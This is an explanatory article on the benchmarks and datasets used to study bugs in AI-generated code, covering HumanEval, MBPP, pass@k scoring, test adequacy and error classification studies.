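# Benchmarks and datasets in studies of bugs in AI-generated code

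## How a code benchmark works and what counts as a bug

Large language models, the AI systems behind tools such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, write code on request, and some of that code is wrong. Researchers collect the faulty code, sort the errors by type and try to explain them. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) examines 126 such studies and now covers work up to June 2026.

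Researchers study bugs in AI-generated code using two kinds of dataset. Some use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of programming tasks with a way to judge each answer, usually by running tests. Others use code that a model has already written for somebody, for example in recorded conversations with ChatGPT, and this code comes with no tests. The choice affects which bugs a study can report, because each task allows only some kinds of mistake, and researchers can count only the mistakes they find through tests or by reading the code.

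### One task from prompt to verdict

*Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (Ghosh Paul, Zhu and Bayley) lists four parts that a benchmark task can have: a description in ordinary language, some context code such as the function's first line, a set of tests, and a reference solution, which is supplied with the task and treated as correct. Not every benchmark has all four, but the small Python task below, invented for illustration, does.

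The model receives this prompt, which combines the context code with the description:

```python
def longest_run(s):
    """Return the length of the longest run of identical
    consecutive characters in s. Return 0 for an empty string.

    >>> longest_run("aaab")
    3
    """
```

The author of the task also writes a reference solution and keeps it from the model:

```python
def longest_run(s):
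    best = current = 0
    previous = None
    for ch in s:
        current = current + 1 if ch == previous else 1
        best = max(best, current)
        previous = ch
    return best
```

The test suite consists of inputs and expected outputs. The author can work out the expected outputs by hand or get them by running the reference solution.

```python
def check(f):
    assert f("") == 0
    assert f("aaab") == 3
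    assert f("abbccc") == 3
```

A language model usually chooses each next piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers therefore speak of "sampling" an answer. Suppose that one sample looks like this:

```python
def longest_run(s):
    best = 0
    current = 1
    for i in range(1, len(s)):
        if s[i] == s[i - 1]:
            current += 1
        else:
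            best = max(best, current)
            current = 1
    return best
```

An evaluation program then runs the answer in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who introduced the HumanEval benchmark in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, built their sandbox with the container system gVisor and firewall rules because generated programs are often incorrect and running them is a security risk. The developers disabled the line that executes the code in the public version of their software, OpenAI's *human-eval*, so that users have to read a warning before they switch it on.

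The first test passes, because an empty string gives the loop nothing to do and the function returns 0. The second passes too: the letter b ends the run of three a's, and at that moment the function stores 3 in `best`. In the third test the string ends while the function is still counting the c's. It never compares that last run with `best`, and it returns 2. The test expects 3, so Python raises an AssertionError, the error that signals a mismatch between an output and the expected one. The evaluation program records "failed". (The other two results that OpenAI's program can record are "passed" and "timed out".)

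In *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) state the usual rule that code counts as correct if it compiles, runs without error and passes every test of the task. Under this rule, code that passes only two of three tests earns no credit.

Earlier researchers mostly judged generated code by comparing its text with that of a reference solution, rather than by running it. They used scores such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts shared word sequences. Programs that do the same job as the reference but are written differently get lower scores. Chen and colleagues found that programs which behaved differently from the reference solution often had higher BLEU scores than programs which behaved identically.

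### Bug, failure and error message

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. From here on, "bug" means a fault in the code that makes it do something other than what the prompt asked.

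In the example, the bug is the missing comparison for the last run. The wrong internal state is the 2 that `best` still holds when the loop ends, and the failure is the 2 that the function returns. The AssertionError is only a message about the failure. The message would have been the same if the function had returned 17 for a different reason.

The word "adjudged" matters because even in ten lines of code, what counts as a bug is partly a matter of judgement. The obvious repair is to change the last line to `return max(best, current)`. This makes the third test pass but the first fail, because `current` starts at 1 and the function now returns 1 for an empty string. The original code had the same bad starting value, but it caused no failure because the comparison was missing. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. One reader of the original answer would count one bug and another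 would count two, and the test result gives no reason to prefer either count.

The error message from a crash can also mislead, although it seems more informative than a failed assertion. In their survey, Gao and colleagues reprint a function by GPT-3.5 that should check whether a dictionary's keys are all lower-case or all upper-case strings. The function calls the string method `islower()` on an integer key, and Python raises an AttributeError. They class this as a semantic bug because the code is valid Python but does not do what the task required. A researcher who sorted answers by error message would file it under attribute errors.

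An explanation of a bug can describe the symptom correctly but get the cause wrong, as *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) shows. In this experiment, language models judged whether programs met their requirements. Where five models had correctly called a program buggy, the researchers compared the models' explanations with the known fault. The explanations matched the symptom in 91 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the set of programs, but matched the type of bug in only 38 to 75%. The experiment tested models as reviewers, so it does not measure how well human researchers do, but it suggests that recognizing a bug's symptom is easier than identifying its cause.

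Some researchers use "bug" more broadly. Gao and colleagues count maintainability problems as bugs, such as a function parameter that the code never uses, even when the output is right. Counts that include such problems are not comparable with counts of failed tests.

### What a passed or failed test suite proves

If the third test were removed from the suite above, the faulty answer would pass. For this reason, Ghosh Paul and colleagues define correctness only relative to a given set of tests. Tests in real projects can miss bugs too. For *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers replaced human-written changes to open-source software with changes written by a model, then reran each project's own tests. Code from GPT-4o passed the test suite in 124 cases and failed it in 19. The researchers also compared the model's code with the human version by hand for all 212 changes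 in the study, and concluded that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code.

A bug can escape because a test is missing or because a test's expected output is wrong. Suppose the author had produced the expected outputs for `longest_run` by running the faulty answer, so that the third test's expected output was 2. The input would still bring out the bug, but the faulty answer would pass. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program's output differs from the correct program's output. It detects the fault only if the faulty output also differs from the test's expected output.

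Hamidi and colleagues measured how often tests triggered faults and how often they detected them, using programs that five models had written for four benchmarks. Of 73,785 faulty programs, they set aside 43,272 that almost any test would expose. From the rest they kept the hardest one for each task, 6,066 in all. They then drew test suites from a pool of tests generated by language models, using three standard measures of thoroughness. On average, these suites triggered between 32 and 39% of the faults, depending on the measure, and detected 1 to 2%. Because the study used deliberately difficult bugs and machine-written tests, the low detection rate does not represent the share of all bugs that tests catch. Hamidi and colleagues attribute much of the gap between triggering and detection to models' tendency to write expected outputs that follow the code they are shown, including its mistakes.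 Showing the models only the task description improved detection by about 6.6% on average.

The altered test that demands 2 also rejects the reference solution and every other correct answer. A vague prompt can have the same effect. If the description of `longest_run` did not mention empty strings, a programmer could reasonably raise an exception for them, and the first test would fail that answer for breaking an unstated rule. Under the definition from Avižienis and colleagues, a failure can also come from a specification that described the function inadequately. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from the history of real code repositories, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests so strict that they rejected working code, and others had tests so thin that incomplete code passed.

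Finally, the machine that runs the tests can fail. OpenAI warns users of its HumanEval software that a shortage of memory may cause correct programs to fail. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports infrastructure errors on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which a model works as an agent, installing software and running commands over many steps. When the evaluation system stopped any run that exceeded its memory or processor allowance, 5.8% of runs ended in infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% when there was no limit. On one task, some models began by installing a large set of data-science libraries, and under tight limits they ran out of memory before writing any solution code that could contain a bug. Tripling the allowance cut infrastructure errors to 2.1% without a clear change in scores, because most of the runs that had crashed would have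 failed anyway, according to Anthropic. With no limit, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under the strictest limits, partly because the extra resources let the model use approaches that could not work before. Researchers studying bugs must also decide how to classify each failed run.

### The pass@k score

Researchers usually summarise the verdicts in a score called pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled answers passes all tests. Chen and colleagues generate n answers for each task, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that pass. The score is the average over all tasks of

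pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k answers, drawn at random from the n, all come from the n−c that failed. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the probability that at least one of them passed.

Suppose a model produces 10 answers to `longest_run` and 3 of them pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 21 ways to choose 5 failing answers from 7 and 252 ways to choose any 5 from 10, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. If the benchmark had one other task, on which all 10 answers failed, that task would score 0 and the benchmark's pass@5 would be about 0.46.

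Chen and colleagues show that it is biased to take the success rate of 0.3 and compute 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, which gives about 0.83. This formula treats the five answers as if each went back into the pool before the next draw, so the same failing answer can turn up twice. They used 200 answers per task to reduce random variation, which can be large with fewer answers. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of repository tasks and found that pass@1 from a single run per task moved by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked.

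Pass@k does not record why answers failed, which is the more serious limitation for studying bugs. The seven failures above could all be the missed last run, or they could be one missed last run, one crash, one endless loop and four misreadings of the prompt, and the score would still be 0.30. Two models with equal scores can therefore have quite different bug mixes (the share of each bug type among the observed failures).

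When a study counts failed answers, a few hard tasks can dominate the mix of bugs. With ten answers per task, a task where every answer fails adds ten failures to the total, while a task where nine pass adds one. Hamidi and colleagues kept a single fault per task to avoid this imbalance.

### Where a dataset can change the bugs observed

The path from task to label offers five places where the choice of dataset can alter the result.

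1. The kind of task determines which mistakes are likely, and Dou and colleagues found different distributions of bugs on common benchmarks and on 140 tasks they had taken from real projects.
2. The context given in the prompt determines what the model must work out alone: the same researchers left out information about library imports, which made a forgotten import a possible bug.
3. The tests decide which bugs show up as failures, as the third test of `longest_run` did for the missing comparison.
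4. Prior exposure in training can remove failures, because a model that has already seen a task and its answer may repeat the answer without solving anything.
5. The labelling turns a failure into a named type of bug, which Dou and colleagues did first with scripts that read the compiler's messages and then with human experts who examined the code.

Two datasets usually differ on several of these points at once, so a difference in their mix of bugs does not by itself show which point caused it.

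## Which datasets bug studies use, and how often

About half of the studies that report bugs in AI-generated code take their tasks or code from an existing public dataset such as HumanEval, according to the survey by Gao and colleagues. This figure depends on which studies they included and how they grouped the datasets, and the grouping is easy to misread.

### How the survey selected its studies

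The first version of the survey appeared in December 2025 and covers 72 studies. The second, from November 2026, covers 126. For the first version, Gao and colleagues searched Google Scholar and the academic database Scopus on 2 April 2025 for work published since January 2020. A follow-up search extended the period to June 2026.

The first search returned 726 records, or 660 after the researchers removed duplicates. They report 33 duplicates but subtracted 33 from both lists; removing one copy of each would have left 693. Screening by title left 382 records, screening by abstract left 178, and reading the full texts left 72. The researchers then found 22 more studies in the reference lists of those 72 and among later papers that cited them.

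Gao and colleagues then filtered the 94 studies by venue. They kept journal articles only from the upper half of the SJR journal ranking, and conference papers only from conferences graded A* or A, the two highest grades in the CORE ranking. This removed 14 studies. Of the remaining 80, 40 focused on bugs in AI-generated code, 32 discussed them in some sections, and 8 mentioned them only briefly. The researchers dropped those 8, which brought the total back to 72.

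Bugs were a side topic in 32 of the 72 studies. This matters for dataset choice because a researcher who mainly wants to show that a new method writes better code has a reason to pick a dataset on which other methods already have scores, regardless of which bugs that dataset can expose.

Gao and colleagues left out papers mainly about security, since other reviews cover those, and papers about repairing code that an AI system had not necessarily written. They also accepted only peer-reviewed work, which rules out preprints and probably favours older datasets, because peer review takes time. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allowed preprints in *Bridging Generation and Training*, their review of quality problems in generated code and training data. They searched a preprint server and four publishers' databases, and the preprint server supplied 913 of their 2,298 records, more than any other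 source.

The venue filter may also have removed good studies because, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, a venue's rank does not necessarily reflect the quality of a study's methods.

Errors in extracting data from the papers also add some uncertainty. Two of the researchers divided the 94 studies between them and recorded the datasets, languages and methods. They then re-extracted the data for a random ten studies from each other's share, found discrepancies in five, and settled them by discussion. Differences of a few percentage points in the results below therefore mean little.

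### Dataset and language shares

The two versions of the survey divide the studies as follows.

| Source of tasks or code | First version (72 studies) | Second version (126 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing public datasets, such as HumanEval, APPS, DevGPT and MBPP | 44% | 50% |
| Datasets the researchers built themselves | 12.5% | 17% |
| Community platforms | 12.5% | 12% |
| Coursework and similar teaching tasks | 10% | 11% |
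| Programming-contest platforms | 10% | 7% |
| Not specified | 11% | 7% |

The survey's text gives only a combined share of 50% for the largest group, with no breakdown by dataset, so the 50% is not a figure for HumanEval alone.

The group is also a mixed one. HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python functions and APPS contains programming-contest problems, all with tests. DevGPT consists of conversations between developers and ChatGPT, without tests, so a study that uses it must find bugs in some other way, for example by static analysis, which means checking code for problems without running it. The share of studies that rely on a benchmark's tests is therefore not the same as the share that use public datasets. (Readers who want to look up APPS should also know that the survey's reference for it leads to a different dataset, Code Clippy, a large collection of code from GitHub.)

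The row for contest platforms counts only studies whose researchers collected problems from such platforms themselves. The first row includes studies that used APPS, although APPS problems come from the same kind of website. The 7% is therefore a lower limit for the share of bug studies that use contest problems.

The first version's percentages correspond to 32, 9, 9, 7, 7 and 8 studies, which add up to 72, so each study seems to belong to only one group. The second version's percentages add up to 104. Rounding six figures to the nearest whole number can add at most three points, so either some studies now count in more than one group or one of the figures is wrong. This weakens the comparison between the versions, because the rise from 44% to 50% could partly come from counting some studies twice rather than from a real shift towards public datasets.

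The language shares changed more. In the first version, 61% of studies examined Python, 41% Java, 12% C++ and 11% JavaScript; a study could count under several languages. In the second version, Python's share fell to 48%. If both percentages refer to all studies, the number that examined Python rose from about 44 to about 60, so only about 16 of the 54 additional studies did. That is surprisingly few, because the share of public datasets rose and HumanEval, MBPP and APPS were all originally Python datasets. Researchers may have used translated versions of these benchmarks, or the later studies may have relied on other public datasets. The drop could also be due to a change in how Gao and colleagues counted languages.

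Gao and colleagues attribute Python's lead partly to the many existing benchmarks written in Python. New studies that use these benchmarks also examine Python, which reinforces its lead. The choice of language affects which bugs a study can find. For example, a Java compiler rejects many type errors that Python reports only when the program runs.

The researchers note that the datasets differ in task complexity, evaluation method and thoroughness of testing, and they do not use their survey to compare bug rates across datasets. The shares in the table are shares of studies, so a study of thousands of programs has the same weight as a study of fifty.

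### Benchmarks published and benchmarks used

Reviews of wider fields report larger totals, but those totals measure different things. A count of published benchmarks includes many that almost no one besides their creators has run. Counting the studies that ran each benchmark shows which ones researchers rely on. Citation counts are a poor substitute because a paper can cite HumanEval in its introduction and then test its models on something else.

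Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, found 273 benchmarks for software tasks in 247 papers since 2014, excluding papers that only applied an existing benchmark. Of these benchmarks, 34.4% concern code generation, 17.7% understanding code, and 15.4% repairing and maintaining it. The pace has been rising. The researchers counted 71 benchmarks from 2024 and projected 109 for 2025.

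A count of this kind overstates the variety of datasets, because many are variants of a few originals. Koohestani and colleagues list four variants of MBPP and 13 of HumanEval, eight of which extend it to other programming or human languages. Most of the variants keep the original tasks and change the language or add tests. A bug study that used three variants of the same benchmark would therefore count as using three datasets, though most of the problems would be the same.

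*Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) covers 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025, more than twice as many as Koohestani and colleagues found for nearly the same years. The difference probably comes mostly from what each group searched for and accepted. Koohestani and colleagues, for example, accepted only benchmarks with publicly available materials. Neither total shows how many bug studies used each benchmark.

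*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews research papers and industry sources, such as technical blogs, about systems in which several AI agents divide up the work of programming. It identifies 37 benchmarks used across 52 studies and lists the studies that use each one. The table below draws on those lists to show how much the studies that use one benchmark overlap with those that use another, for some of the most common benchmarks.

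| Benchmark | Kind of task | Studies that used it | Of these, also used HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Short functions | 29 | – |
| MBPP | Short functions | 18 | 18 |
| APPS | Contest problems | 6 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench | Issues in real repositories | 6 | 2 |
| SWE-Bench Lite | 300 issues from SWE-Bench | 4 | 2 |
| MLAgentBench | Machine-learning projects | 3 | 0 |

HumanEval appears in 56% of the 52 studies and MBPP in 35%. Every study that used MBPP or APPS also used HumanEval, so the 53 uses of these three benchmarks come from only 29 studies. Eight studies used the repository tasks in SWE-Bench or its Lite version, and only three of these studies also used HumanEval.

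If bug researchers choose benchmarks in the same way, results on HumanEval and MBPP would often come from the same studies, with the same models and labelling rules, so they would be less independent than they look. Few studies would cover both short functions and repository changes, so bugs in the two kinds of task would be hard to compare.

Most of the other benchmarks in the review appear in very few studies. Twenty of the 37 appear in only one study each, and seven of those twenty appear in the same study.

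The review is itself biased towards well-known benchmarks, because Rasheed and colleagues admitted studies that evaluated systems on benchmarks such as HumanEval, SWE-Bench, APPS and MBPP or on other measurable tasks. They searched for papers in June 2025, so the counts miss any later move towards newer benchmarks.

In a smaller review closer to the subject of bugs, *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026) examined 24 studies of the correctness, security and maintainability of generated code. They name three studies that used problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding-interview questions, and two that used HumanEval. Two others drew on GitHub repositories and one on DevGPT. These are examples rather than full counts, and together with the other examples in their summary they account for 16 of the 24 studies.

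One of the LeetCode studies tested GitHub Copilot on 2,033 problems, about twelve times as many as HumanEval has. Ranking datasets by the amount of code examined, rather than by the number of studies, could therefore produce quite a different order.

Garousi and colleagues also name three studies that used scenarios from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of security weakness types. Such datasets would be rare in the survey by Gao and colleagues because it excludes security papers. The two reviews share one ambiguity. Garousi and colleagues class DevGPT as real-world data when describing datasets but list it under benchmark-based evaluation when describing methods.

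### Why researchers keep using old benchmarks

HumanEval was released in 2021, and Koohestani and colleagues report that recent models score close to 100% on it. They also report that it was downloaded 82,000 times in July 2025 from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one automated evaluation can fetch the same files many times, but this many downloads shows that the benchmark was still in active use.

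Papers from 2026 that use HumanEval and MBPP give some of the reasons. Most of these papers aim to improve models rather than study bugs, and there are too few of them to show how common each reason is.

The first advantage is low cost. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested how well seven models could repair their own faulty code, using all 164 HumanEval tasks and a cleaned set of 257 MBPP tasks. The researchers ran the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, through a free service and spent less than $20 in total on Google's Gemini models, including debugging runs. They concede that both benchmarks are relatively easy by 2025 standards and that the method needs testing on harder ones.

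Repository benchmarks appear to be more expensive to run. The full SWE-Bench has 2,294 issues, and according to Rasheed and colleagues, the 300-issue SWE-Bench Lite is meant to reduce the cost of evaluation.

For a bug study, human labour may cost more than computing. Purdue University's *LLM Code Error*, a website that accompanies a study of model errors on HumanEval, presents at most 164 incorrect answers per model. An answer can contain several errors, and the researchers analysed the characteristics of each error, but a small team can read that much code. APPS has 10,000 problems, so a model that failed a quarter of them would produce 2,500 incorrect answers, and most teams would have to sample them.

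Old benchmarks also come with tests and reference solutions. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a paper about pretraining language models, describes HumanEval as a standard benchmark in which each task has a reference solution and several tests. Each MBPP task has a reference solution and three tests. Researchers who collect their own tasks have to write and check the solutions and tests themselves.

Many new benchmarks ignore code coverage, which is how much of a program the tests run. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* found nearly as many benchmarks that ignore it from 2025 as from the previous ten years combined. In an accompanying study of people in the field, the researchers traced such problems to the effort required and to a lack of awareness that they matter. A newer benchmark may therefore have harder tasks without better tests, so researchers who keep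 using a familiar one are not necessarily being careless.

Another reason to choose a dataset is comparison with earlier work. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates a training method on HumanEval, MBPP, their extended versions HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems that its developers keep updating. The researchers say they chose these benchmarks because earlier studies used them extensively. They also follow earlier work in using APPS+, a version of APPS, only to train and tune their models. A review that counted every dataset the paper used would include APPS+, even though the paper reports no test results on it.

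Two studies that use the same benchmark may not be fairly comparable, because they may use different tasks from it. The full MBPP has 974 tasks, but this paper uses 378 and *How Many Tries Does It Take?* uses 257. If one study found more type errors on MBPP than another, differences in the tasks as well as the models might explain it. A bug study needs to state which version and subset it used, and ideally identify the task behind each bug.

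The extended versions have not replaced the originals. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as a remedy for answers that passed only because the original tests were too weak, but still uses the originals alongside them. Using both lets readers compare new results with old ones and see results under stricter tests. An old benchmark's usage count can therefore keep rising after researchers have recognised its weaknesses.

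Koohestani and colleagues add that researchers fall back on popular benchmarks because so many are scattered across so many papers that it is hard to find one that fits their question. To make the search easier, they built BenchScout, a tool that groups benchmarks by the similarity of the papers that describe them. The 22 people who tried it rated its usefulness for finding benchmarks at 4.0 out of 5, but the trial did not measure whether they went on to use different benchmarks in their research.

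Gao and colleagues warn that a model may be out of date by the time a study of it appears, and the same applies to the dataset. OpenAI's GPT models, some as old as GPT-2, appear in 108 of their 126 studies. Even a survey that runs to June 2026 therefore largely describes the bugs that earlier models made on the benchmarks researchers preferred at the time.

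## HumanEval and MBPP: short, self-contained functions

HumanEval and MBPP both date from the summer of 2021, and each of their tasks asks for one short Python function. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI wrote the 164 HumanEval tasks by hand because they had trained their model, Codex, on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to problems from many other sources. MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, has 974 tasks. Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, had the tasks written by crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python, who were allowed to consult the internet.

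### What the model sees

A HumanEval prompt consists of the function's first line and a docstring, the comment that describes what the function should do. Most docstrings include examples. This is task 121 in shortened form:

```python
def solution(lst):
    """... return the sum of all of the odd elements
    that are in even positions.

    solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) ==> 12
    ...
    """
```

The function must add 5 and 7 to reach 12, so positions start at zero. A 12-billion-parameter version of Codex had a 17% chance of passing this task with a single answer. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reprints a wrong answer by GPT-3.5 that starts its loop at the second element and therefore returns 1 for this list. The model seems to have counted positions from one, although the examples in the prompt rule that out.

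HumanEval has 7.7 tests per task on average, and the model does not see them. In the original MBPP experiments, the prompt contained all three of the task's tests. These tests help define the task, which is usually described in a single sentence. Task 21, for instance, reads "Write a function to find m number of multiples of n." Only the tests make clear that the first multiple should be n rather than 0.

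Showing a model the tests also lets it write code that passes them but doesn't solve the general problem. One MBPP task is to check whether a number is a Woodall number (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on). The only Woodall number in the tests is 383, and Google's largest model wrote a function that checked only for 383. Austin and colleagues found that such cases were rare.

MBPP's reference solutions have a median length of five lines and a maximum of 50. Austin and colleagues sampled 100 tasks and tagged 58 as mathematical, 43 as list processing and 19 as string processing, with some tasks in more than one group. They also found that some task descriptions were vague or did not match their tests, so they checked and edited 426 of MBPP's tasks by hand.

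### Bugs that these tasks cannot show

MBPP's crowdworkers were instructed to write self-contained functions that print nothing. HumanEval's functions are also self-contained. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022) point out in *MultiPL-E* that these functions take and return plain values such as numbers, strings and lists. The tests compare the returned value with the expected one.

This design leaves out the context in which many bugs arise. The tasks have no configuration files to misread, no database connections to leave open, no users whose permissions the code should check, and no other modules whose functions the model could call with the wrong arguments. Nothing persists between calls, so a model has little opportunity to write code that works the first time and fails the second. The tests also miss most side effects, so a function that returns the right result but also reorders the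 caller's list would usually pass.

Occasionally a model writes code that depends on outside input when the task doesn't require it. One HumanEval task asks how many collisions occur when two groups of n cars drive towards each other. Codex answered with a program that asked the user to type in the cars' starting positions, and it crashed because there was no user to enter them. Cassano and colleagues counted about 26,000 errors in Codex's Python answers, and this was the only one of its kind.

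Missing imports are more common, because even a short function may need a library. In one answer, Codex used Python's `Counter` without importing it, which raises a NameError, Python's error for an undefined name. But some NameErrors may come from the evaluation procedure. Models tend to keep generating text after they finish the requested function, so Chen and colleagues cut each answer off where a new top-level function, class or comment begins. If the requested function calls a helper defined further down, the cut removes the helper and the call raises a NameError.

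### Which programming concepts the tasks cover

HumanEval and MBPP cover a narrow range even among standalone functions. In *PythonSaga*, Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024) listed 38 programming concepts and asked five computer science postgraduate students, each with at least three years of Python experience, to label all 164 HumanEval tasks and a random 164 from MBPP. For each task, the students chose the one concept that mattered most for solving it and rated the task's difficulty.

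| | HumanEval | MBPP sample |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the five most common concepts | 72.1% | 77.3% |
| Tasks in advanced concepts | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Rated easy | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| Rated medium | 14.6% | 10.4% |
| Rated hard | 0.6% | 0% |

The five common concepts are mathematics, control flow and conditions, basic data structures, variables and data types, and built-in functions. Fourteen concepts did not appear, including object-oriented programming, linked lists, trees, graphs and backtracking. A bug study on these benchmarks will therefore find many wrong conditions and arithmetic errors, but hardly any mistakes in operations such as updating the links of a tree.

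Assigning only one concept to each task probably exaggerates the gaps, since "absent" means that no student considered the concept the most important one for any task. HumanEval's task 129, for example, asks for the path with the smallest sum through a grid of numbers, which another reader might well call a graph problem. The difficulty ratings also come from experienced programmers, and all five students agreed on only about 40% of the tasks in each set.

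Yadav and colleagues then built a more balanced benchmark of 185 tasks, also called PythonSaga, on which GPT-4 passed only 12% with a single answer. That figure is weaker evidence than their labelling study. In the sample task they print, one test expects the text "No, it is possible", which the reference solution never returns, so it would fail its own tests. No model solved any of the tasks on basic data structures, one of the most common concepts in HumanEval, which suggests that the wording or the tests of some tasks were at fault.

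### Bug studies built on HumanEval

Austin and colleagues published an early breakdown of errors along with MBPP. For their largest model, more than 63% of failures were failed assertions, and the rest were crashes and syntax errors. A failed assertion doesn't identify the bug, so explaining most failures required reading the code.

Wang and colleagues did this reading for HumanEval in the study behind Purdue University's error website. They took one answer per task from each of six models, with random variation switched off, and collected 557 incorrect answers.

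| Model | Released | Wrong answers, of 164 | Share of the 557 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder-1.3B | April 2022 | 144 | 26% |
| SantaCoder | April 2023 | 139 | 25% |
| CodeGen-16B | March 2022 | 110 | 20% |
| StarCoder | May 2023 | 104 | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 42 | 8% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 18 | 3% |

Nineteen of these answers had passed every test, and the researchers caught them only by reading the code. For example, GPT-3.5's function for converting numbers to another base returned an empty string for 0.

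The researchers debugged the answers step by step and labelled each error by its cause and its location in the code. They followed the model's own approach where it differed from the reference solution, so an unusual method did not count as an error. Four of them first labelled ten answers independently, and their agreement was poor, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.37 for causes and 0.32 for locations (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They attributed this to missing categories. After two rounds of revision they had 13 causes and 14 locations, and two researchers labelled the remaining answers with a kappa of 0.91 on both. The process took 328 person-hours, or about 35 minutes per answer.

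The most common causes of errors across the six models were a wrong approach to the problem and an incorrect condition. More than 40% of the errors involved a wrong or missing block of code rather than a slip in a single expression. Most of the incorrect answers ran without compilation errors.

Smaller models failed differently from larger ones. Between 7 and 25% of the wrong answers from the four smaller models were meaningless code, such as a function body that does nothing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced none. At a rate of 7%, their 60 wrong answers would have included about four, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The larger models' mistakes more often involved a constant or a calculation. One task asks for the number of sentences that start with the word "I", but GPT-4 checked only for the letter, so its code would also count a sentence starting with "It".

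Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-4's errors had only 9 of the 13 causes. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 makes fewer kinds of mistakes, because it gave only 18 wrong answers, and rare causes could easily be missing from so few. Half of the 557 answers in the pooled results come from the two smallest models, so those results reflect the bugs of weak models from 2022 and 2023 much better than those of GPT-4.

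The types of failure also varied with prompt length. For prompts of more than 150 words, the researchers classed 64% of failures as "garbage code", which covers meaningless code, answers containing only comments, and wrong approaches. Most HumanEval prompts are much shorter, so a benchmark with longer descriptions might have produced a different mix of bugs from the same models.

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had earlier studied three models in *An Empirical Study of Code Generation Errors made by Large Language Models*. All seven researchers on the six-model study also worked on this earlier one, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

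A much faster way to label errors is to use Python's error messages. *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models* (2024) ran each of 14 models on HumanEval ten times and sorted 12,837 errors into 14 types this way. It then looked for causes within the types. Some NameErrors, for example, occurred because a model defined a function and then called it by a different name. GPT-3.5's miscounted positions and GPT-4's misreading of "I" would both count as AssertionErrors here. Because each task was run 140 times, one hard task could also account for 140 errors.

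Newer studies that use HumanEval differ in what they count. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) classifies hallucinations, or content a model has made up, in 3,120 answers from models including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder. Only 820 of the answers are for HumanEval tasks; the rest are for tasks from the CoderEval benchmark.

It would be difficult to repeat the study by Wang and colleagues with 2026 models. A model that passes 98% of HumanEval gives only three wrong answers, too few to show how errors are distributed across 13 causes. Researchers could collect more failures by sampling each task hundreds of times, but these would probably come from the same few tasks.

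### The same tasks in other languages

Cassano and colleagues built MultiPL-E to compare models across programming languages on the same problems. It translates HumanEval and MBPP from Python into 18 other languages.

For each language, the researchers wrote a small program, typically about 200 lines long, that converts the function's first line, the tests, the description and, where the language requires them, the types. They did not need to translate any solutions because the model writes them. MBPP has no type annotations, so MultiPL-E infers the types from the values in the tests. It also replaces Python terms in the descriptions. For Perl, a "dictionary" becomes a "hash" and "True" becomes 1. The researchers dropped three HumanEval tasks whose prompts contained helper functions. In some typed languages they lost up to five more, because the Python version accepts values of any type and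 the target language has no equivalent.

For MBPP, they also removed the tests from each prompt and added the function's first line. Without that line, a model given only the description could use a different function name from the one the tests call, and every test would fail.

Cassano and colleagues classified the errors in Codex's HumanEval answers in four languages. The shares below are calculated from their published counts, which can include several errors from one answer.

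| | Python | C# | Swift | Racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors counted | 26,139 | 31,580 | 21,623 | 29,388 |
| Wrong output | 65% | 71% | 46% | 35% |
| Undefined names, functions or types | 11% | 5% | 33% | 20% |
| Type errors | 0.5% | 1% | 12% | 17% |
| Other, such as time-outs | 23% | 22% | 8% | 27% |

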